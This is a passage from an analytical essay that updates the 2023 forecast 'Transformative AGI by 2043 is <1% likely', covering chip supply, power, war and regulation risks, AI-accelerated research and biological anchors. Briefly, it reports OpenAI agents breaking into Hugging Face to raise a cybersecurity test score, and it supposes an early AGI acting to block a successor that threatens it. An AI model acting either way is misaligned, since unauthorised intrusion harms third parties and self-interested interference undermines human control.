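In the car industry, such a delay lasted about three years, even though cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older designs. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020, then couldn't get enough chips when buyers returned. They made about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue.

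### Chips, money and power since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, used about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers made into chips in 2025. That is roughly 400,000 wafers, already twice the yearly output the third level requires.

Much of this growth came from taking a larger share of existing production, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said was possible. The fourth level requires 2 million wafers a year, about 60% of the advanced wafers in Epoch's estimate, so AI companies could in principle reach it by outbidding phone and computer makers. The fifth level requires six times that entire supply, so many new factories would have to be built.

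According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main constraint on AI chip production until early 2025 was the packaging that joins processors to memory, and after that it was the memory itself rather than wafers. All three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced wafers to become scarcer too. A forecast based on wafers alone can therefore be too optimistic about how soon finished chips will arrive.

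Even so, computing capacity has grown quickly. By May 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The low estimate in the 2023 paper calls for about 2 billion, a hundred times more. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that pace, it would reach 2 billion in five years. Better chips alone might provide growth of roughly 50% a year if spending stayed level, and at that rate it would take less than twelve years.

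Recent spending has made one of the paper's warnings outdated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that 100 gigawatts of power plants could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made". *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and considers $1 trillion likely in 2027. Not all of that is for AI, and much of it is spent on equipment that wears out. Google, for example, spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking.

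The four companies can't keep raising their spending this fast from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. AI share prices also dropped sharply that autumn. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Four more doublings would bring it to 22%, more than all American private investment today. AI would have to be earning enormous sums by then, though AI that met the $25 limit probably would be.

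Electricity supply has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts by late 2025, already above the 10 gigawatts in the third level. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Chips have also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, they would be 100 times as efficient after 14 years, which is about as fast as the 2023 paper assumed.

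Power plant construction may not keep up with data centres for much longer. Developers can build a working data centre on empty land in under two years, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the average for a thermal power plant at about four years and for a nuclear one at about a decade. Solar and wind farms take about two, but they need batteries or other backup to run a data centre day and night. Demand for electricity also rises as cars and heating switch from fossil fuels, which leaves less for AI. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply and that outside providers had delivered data centre capacity behind schedule, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

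This progress justifies higher odds at the middle levels. If the third level now has the same odds as the first two, and the fourth has the odds that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the third, the average rises from 46% to 55%. Correcting the power figures lowers it to 46% again.

### How the cost step changes these odds

The more computation each AI worker uses, the more it costs and the more chips AI labour needs. At the rental price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, a worker that needs a whole chip from 2038 costs $2.50 an hour, and 250 million such workers need 5 million wafers. If each worker needs only a tenth of a chip, the cost falls to 25 cents an hour and the number of wafers to 500,000.

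This makes the top of the table hard to reconcile with the previous step. A hundred million wafers would yield 5 billion chips. Renting them for even half the year would cost about $55 per hour of AI work, and the highest levels would cost far more. Those levels come from the upper estimates for training, but the $25 limit also has to cover training. If the cost step has succeeded, the three highest levels should be almost impossible, unless chips improve mainly by becoming cheaper to make, so that the same money buys more wafers.

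Averaging only the four lower levels gives 79% with the paper's own odds and 80% with the odds adjusted for power and for progress since 2023. Either figure raises the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Much of the difficulty in this step is therefore the cost of computation, which is already reflected in the 16%.

The investment required varies just as widely. If AI needs 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, the 25 million chips would cost $850 billion at the H100's launch price of $34,000, a little more than the four companies expect to invest in 2026. If it needs 10^18, the chips would cost $85 trillion, most of the world's annual output.

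## How likely are regulation, war, pandemics or depression to delay AI past 2043?

Even with working algorithms, cheap chips and enough money, companies could miss the 2043 deadline because of a war or a ban. In the last five of their ten steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding a delay at 70% for regulation, 90% for delays caused by AI itself, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depressions. They put the chance of avoiding all five at 38%. For these estimates, they assume that AGI would probably arrive in the last five years before the deadline.

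### Where the five numbers come from

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* presents its figures for delays caused by regulation and by AI itself as guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that societies have held back biological weapons since the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. They expect AI to give governments strong reasons to act, including fears of job losses and extinction. Nuclear power is the most useful of these precedents because, unlike cloning, it was worth a great deal of money. But Western countries cut back on new reactors while China kept building them, so the precedent also suggests that restrictions in some countries need not stop a technology elsewhere.

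The 10% risk of delay from AI itself covers the possibility that an early AGI is very capable but too expensive to use widely. This AGI might warn people against building a more powerful successor, or act to prevent one, perhaps because the successor would threaten it too.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war delays AGI past 2043, based on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause the delay. Most of that risk comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. The chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, said an invasion would make its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Even a bloodless takeover could therefore stop production.

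The forecasts behind the 40% are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. At a constant yearly risk, that becomes 36% over 15 years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat as a reasonable estimate for an invasion. But a clash at sea could kill 100 people without affecting any chip factories.

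A higher estimate, 71%, comes from polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted military conflict within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tentatively treat that share as the yearly probability of conflict, but the share of experts who predict a conflict is not the same as its probability. If every expert thought the chance of conflict was 10%, none of them would predict one, and the share would be 0%.

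The pandemic estimate starts from a 1% yearly chance of a natural pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, or 18% over twenty years. It puts the chance that such a pandemic delays AGI past 2043 at 5%, because vaccines might arrive quickly or the disruption might be short. Engineered pandemics add another 5%. The figure for natural pandemics may be too high, since COVID-19 disrupted chip supplies for years, yet OpenAI published GPT-3 in the pandemic's first months and AI kept advancing.

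Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count one depression in about 200 years that clearly slowed technology, the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by over 40%. That gives a 10% chance of another in twenty years, and they assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, so the risk of delay is 5%. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but doubling the risk to 10% would lower the overall forecast by only about a twentieth. A slump confined to AI might be more likely. AI share prices fell in autumn 2026 without a depression, and a longer fall could cut off the money for chips and power plants.

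### Taiwan since 2023

In May 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. In 2025, the odds on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) were almost the same, at 30% and 41%. In November 2025, forecasters on that question gave only a 10% chance of an invasion by 2028. On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2035, which could stop chip exports even if no troops landed.

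Other forecasters saw much less danger in the short term. In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. If that rate held for the 16 years from the end of 2026 to the deadline, the cumulative probability would be a little over a quarter.

The rate may not hold, because the danger seems to have shifted to later years. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. Anti-corruption purges have set back China's military, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the risk to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

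Taiwan's local elections of 2026 gave no clear sign of who will win. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reported that the DPP made large gains but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, was less reassuring than the officials, saying on 5 December that China was growing more confident that it could take the island (Howard Altman, 2026, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

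The 75% chance that a war causes a long enough delay is at least as uncertain as the chance of war. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to be due at any time in the last five years before the deadline. A 20-month delay would then push only a third of cases past 2043, and the chance that war doesn't delay AGI past 2043 would rise from 70% to 87%. A 15-year collapse would push every case past the deadline. For 75% of cases to miss it, the delay has to be almost four years. That is plausible if the fighting destroys the factories, since new ones take years to build, but less plausible for a short blockade.

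### Do rivals slow AI down or speed it up?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that progress towards AGI makes war more likely. A Russian or Chinese leader who saw an American company about to automate most work would fear for the country's exports and military power, and might attack before that happened. Without this effect, they lean towards a 30% chance of war over Taiwan and a 10% chance of global war. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 37%, and approaching AGI raises it by only three percentage points, to 40%.

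A frightened rival could also respond by building AI faster. Competition has already weakened one company's promise to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's original safety policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

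Support for slowing down grew a few months later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This only partly resembles the delay that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined, because the agents gave no warning about a dangerous successor. It was also not a lasting obstacle. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in only parts of OpenAI's work on its most advanced models, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

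In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, other major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

But Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December. He called the chances of such a freeze "very low" but thought it was worth trying for, according to *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026). A freeze would be hard to trust without verification, because countries can break agreements in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its biological weapons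 programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

Governments have so far done more to regulate how companies manage risk than to limit how capable AI can become. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that draw on the companies' own safety policies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models and restrict the models' sale, which could keep a model out of Europe without stopping its development elsewhere. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued leading American AI companies to block work on more advanced models. A ruling in the nonprofits' favor would not bind Chinese companies.

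Tougher laws are possible. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans regard AI as a critical threat to vital US interests over the next decade. The evidence for a deliberate slowdown is therefore stronger than in 2023, but an effective one probably needs an agreement between the United States and China. A 30% chance of a long enough delay is reasonable if AGI is due around 2040, because a three-year pause would then be enough, but it is much too high if AGI is due in 2030.

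Rivalry also connects the risks of regulation and war, because hostile countries are more likely to fight and less likely to agree to slow AI down. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative, with a 50% risk of delay from regulation and 10% from war, or hostile, with a 10% risk from regulation and 50% from war. Each risk still averages 30%, as in the forecast, but the chance of avoiding both is 45%, compared with 49% if the risks were independent. The connection therefore slightly supports a lower forecast, unless hostility also speeds up AI enough to make up for the difference.

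### How the arrival date changes the odds

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years may want to reduce these risks substantially. An early arrival leaves less time for something to go wrong, and a longer delay is then needed to miss the deadline. If the yearly risk is constant and adds up to a 38% chance of escape over twenty years, the odds change like this:

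| AGI due at the start of | Years of risk from 2023 | Chance of escape | Delay needed to miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 78% | 15 years |
| 2033 | 10 | 61% | 10 years |
| 2038 | 15 | 48% | 5 years |
| 2043 | 20 | 38% | Almost none |

The chances of escape in the upper rows are too low in one respect, because they reflect the shorter time in which a disruption could occur but not the longer delay it would have to cause to push AGI past 2043. Few plausible wars or depressions would cause a ten-year delay.

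However, the risk of regulation is poorly described by a constant yearly rate. Governments are likely to act when AI becomes alarming, whether that happens in 2030 or 2040, and the same is true of warnings from AI itself. If those two risks stay the same and only the risks of war, pandemics and depression shrink with the shorter period, AGI due in 2033 has a 49% chance of avoiding them all, instead of 61%. Even then, a law or treaty would have to delay AGI by ten years to push it past 2043. A permanent ban could do that, but a pause to improve safeguards probably wouldn't.

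None of the five events had derailed AI by the end of 2026. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance that none will do so in the remaining 16 years is 46%, up from the original 38%. This change alone raises the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

The date matters much more to someone optimistic about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives the software and hardware steps a combined chance of 50% and expects them to succeed by 2033. Using the original 38% chance of avoiding derailment would give 19%. Using 61% instead gives 31%, before allowing for the longer delay needed to push AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar adjustment when they extend the deadline to 2100, raising the chance of avoiding all five derailments to about 72% because there would be decades to recover from a war or a pandemic.

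## Will AI speed up its own development, or will slow adoption limit its effects?

Most of the ten probabilities are based on how long similar things have taken in the past, such as bringing a new transistor to mass production or learning a profession. If AI that falls short of AGI can do much of the work on the later steps, those past rates stop being a good guide. For example, at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, cutting running costs 1,000-fold takes about eight years. If research went twice as fast, it would take four.

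Faster research could do a lot for algorithms, learning speed and running costs, but a chip factory would still take years to build. If a reader is convinced that AI will automate AI research and raises those three steps to 90% each, the forecast rises from 0.4% to 7.6%, with the other seven steps unchanged. A much higher forecast requires believing that AI will also speed up factories and robots, or that transformative AI doesn't need them.

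### Steam, electricity and chip design

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed up its own development this much, because earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Electricity powers the factories that make generators. For decades, engineers have designed chips with software that runs on earlier chips.

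In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give three further reasons why AI may not speed up its own development much. Early versions of a technology are expensive, so the first AGI may cost more than the researchers it could replace. Research also needs money and experiments, and a chemist who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for the reaction to finish. Finally, companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. On hardware, they add that AI cannot get around the physical limits on energy efficiency. But they rank acceleration by AI as their second-largest uncertainty about the supply of chips and power.

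The historical comparison is good evidence about partial automation. If AI made 80% of the work in a research project instantaneous and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the project would go only five times faster. Chip-design software fits this pattern because it took over tasks such as layout and checking while engineers kept the rest. The comparison is much weaker for AI that does all the work, because people had to do the inventing at every stage of the Industrial Revolution, including each improvement to the steam engine.

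### When does the loop speed up?

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of this process for Open Philanthropy in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. A *takeoff* is the transition from AI that does some human work to AI that does all of it. Davidson's model splits the economy and AI research into tasks, and assumes that AI needs more effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to master more of them. Each newly automated task speeds up research on software and chips, or raises economic output, which funds more chips. The resulting increase in effective computation lets AI take over more tasks, though the tasks that people still do slow this cycle. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to being able to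 do all of it.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider whether software could improve quickly once AI has fully automated AI research, even if nobody built more chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new gain takes more work. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

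Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires about 1.4 times as much research, but the AI workforce has doubled, so it takes only 8.5 months. The two after that take 6 months and a little over 4. By this arithmetic, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, but progress would reach some limit first, such as the minimum computation a task requires.

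If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The workforce only doubles each time, so the second doubling takes 24 months, the third 48 and the fourth 96. AI still improves itself without human help, but more and more slowly.

These examples assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but the researchers also need chips to train the models that test their ideas. Suppose that doubling the researchers without adding chips increases research output only 1.4-fold. In the first example, the second doubling requires 1.4 times as much research, so it takes 12 months again, as does every later one. Doublings then get faster only if *r* exceeds 2.

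Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the threshold returns to 1. This is plausible for small experiments but less so for techniques whose value shows up only in the largest models, because testing those takes a training run close to the largest a company can afford.

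Data from AI companies haven't settled how much experiments matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power in the first model, but not in the second, which accounted for experiments growing along with the leading AI models.

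### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson explains why this can overestimate *r*. Suppose a company's new model uses 3×10^25 FLOP, and the previous year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But the company also tripled its training computation, and some techniques work better at larger scale. Tested at the old scale, the same algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson made up these numbers and considers the bias small, but they would lower an estimated *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, so even a modest bias matters when the true value is close to 1.

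Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. They ask how much each extra point must raise research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is:

return to research × growth in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The *return to research*, the same ratio that Davidson describes, is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 is the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds to the score, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

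The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if they are right, that is a gain of only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. But they also think each point now raises productivity by more than it used to, so they don't rule out passing the threshold soon.

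The feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development might also weaken as it runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and after that more robots of the same height don't help.

Data could be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. AI can help filter and produce data, so it could still speed up its own development, but AI that is only good at rewriting code would miss the larger source of progress.

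### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers in early 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

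METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now seemed to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work where AI helped most. The original finding is out of date, but it is still a reason to doubt self-reports, which make up much of the evidence from AI companies.

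Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates that an eightfold increase in code plausibly makes researchers more than twice as productive. The *Notes* also report that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular programming test.

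The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026. Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and criticized the survey's sample size and framing, adding that accurate answers to such questions are difficult to get.

Direct tests show large gains on well-defined research. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A fourfold speedup takes a skilled person four to eight hours. Anthropic also had a team of AI agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's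 full ability. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. In 64% of cases, an AI judge with access to each session's outcome preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This improvement within five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked cases where they had made mistakes.

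### Is AI already improving faster?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

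Outsiders can't check that last figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, around the time companies introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

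Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. AI ability grows with both computation and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times faster. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since discoveries also get harder, Cotra settles on roughly ten. This estimate depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for two thirds, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster would take a fourfold speed-up in labour instead of a sixfold one.

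Cotra notes that Anthropic staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, triple the fourfold gain reported in March. By the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, this increase would pass the 15% threshold only if the models had gained fewer than about seven points since March. The comparison also relies on two sets of self-reports, the kind of evidence that misled METR's programmers in 2025.

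### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use *pretraining loss* to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and lower is better.

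OpenAI released losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

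AI-driven research could explain this, but so could a backlog of human work. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described the model that broke the pattern as two years of research producing results at once. The earlier results fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and credits most of OpenAI's progress in between to later stages of training. It also mentions a concern that the small sample or a change in how models divide up text could have distorted the curve.

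If the cause is a backlog, it will run out and loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas AI-driven research should keep it falling fast. There have been too few models since February to tell which explanation is right. Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve that month, also noted that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

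### From capable AI to changed workplaces

Even if AI research speeds up, the rest of the economy may not. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* abilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in most jobs. AI companies can check quickly whether a program runs faster, but not whether a new way of teaching children works. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities are more likely to improve rapidly first. AI could then quickly produce many results in mathematics and programming while changing hospitals and building sites slowly.

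Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and companies to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. For example, factories gained little at first from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades.

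In July 2025, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that people were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise, and that AI able to automate research could advance very far before most companies adopted it. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI automating AI research within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that if it reached that level soon, it would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about when such AI will exist, and less about what would happen next.

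So far, companies in general have changed little. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, found that about 70% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers mostly describe chatbots, since AI agents that can work alone for hours appeared only late in the period surveyed. Still, a technology that was about to do most of the world's work would have to raise productivity far more than these executives expected.

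AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption. Anthropic went from writing almost all of its code by hand to writing less than a fifth of it that way in about 15 months. Programmers elsewhere have also moved quickly, and Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Because the people who build AI are also the fastest to adopt it, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent the software loop from starting. It could still leave the loop short of money. AI companies depend heavily on investors, who will eventually want to see customers, and on local consent for new data centres. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

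The ten steps in the 0.4% forecast leave out the time employers need to reorganise, so the forecast is too high if transformative AGI has to be in use throughout the economy by 2043. If cheap AI able to do nearly every job existed by 2033, employers would have ten years to adopt it, a quarter of the time factories took to adopt electricity. Ten years might be enough, because desk work needs no new buildings and AI that capable could plan much of the reorganisation. A reader who gives that an even chance would halve their estimate of the probability that AGI is in widespread use by 2043, but would not change their estimate of the probability that it exists by then.

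## How do forecasts based on computing power and past technologies reach higher odds?

Before the two contests, Open Philanthropy's staff had forecast transformative AI by asking broader questions than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. They asked how soon anyone could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, and how often ambitious technologies succeed within a few decades of the first serious attempt. Depending on the question and the inputs, they estimated a probability of roughly 10% to 50% by the early 2040s, close to the range among the contest's judges.

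### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates when an AI developer could first afford to train a single model that, once copied widely, would count as transformative AI. Nobody has trained such a model, so she took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. That amount depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she used six versions, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains them.

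The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra's median is higher, about 10^28 FLOP, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because a very low figure would mean that the AI of 2020 was already nearly transformative.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, and estimated the total at about 10^41 FLOP.

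Three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, with a margin, and ask how much practice it needs. That depends on the *horizon length*, roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model helped. A model that predicts the next word finds out within a second, while one that runs research projects might wait months. So:

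training computation = FLOP/s × seconds per data point × number of data points

Multiplying 10^16 FLOP/s by a horizon of nearly nine hours and Cotra's median of 22 trillion data points gives about 7×10^33 FLOP. The genome anchor also assumes brain-like computation, but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

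### When training becomes affordable

The other half of Cotra's report projects how much computation a developer could afford. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and in 2022 she estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8×10^18 FLOP in 2025. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and spending would double about as often until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years.

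A simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor, with algorithms halving the need every three years, goes like this:

- The 2025 budget buys $1 billion × 3.8×10^18, or 3.8×10^27 FLOP.
- The anchor's median is 3×10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Five years of better algorithms cut that to about 10^34.
- The need is then about 2.5 million times the budget, a gap of 21 doublings.
- Prices and spending each close 0.4 doublings a year and algorithms close 0.33, which makes 1.13.
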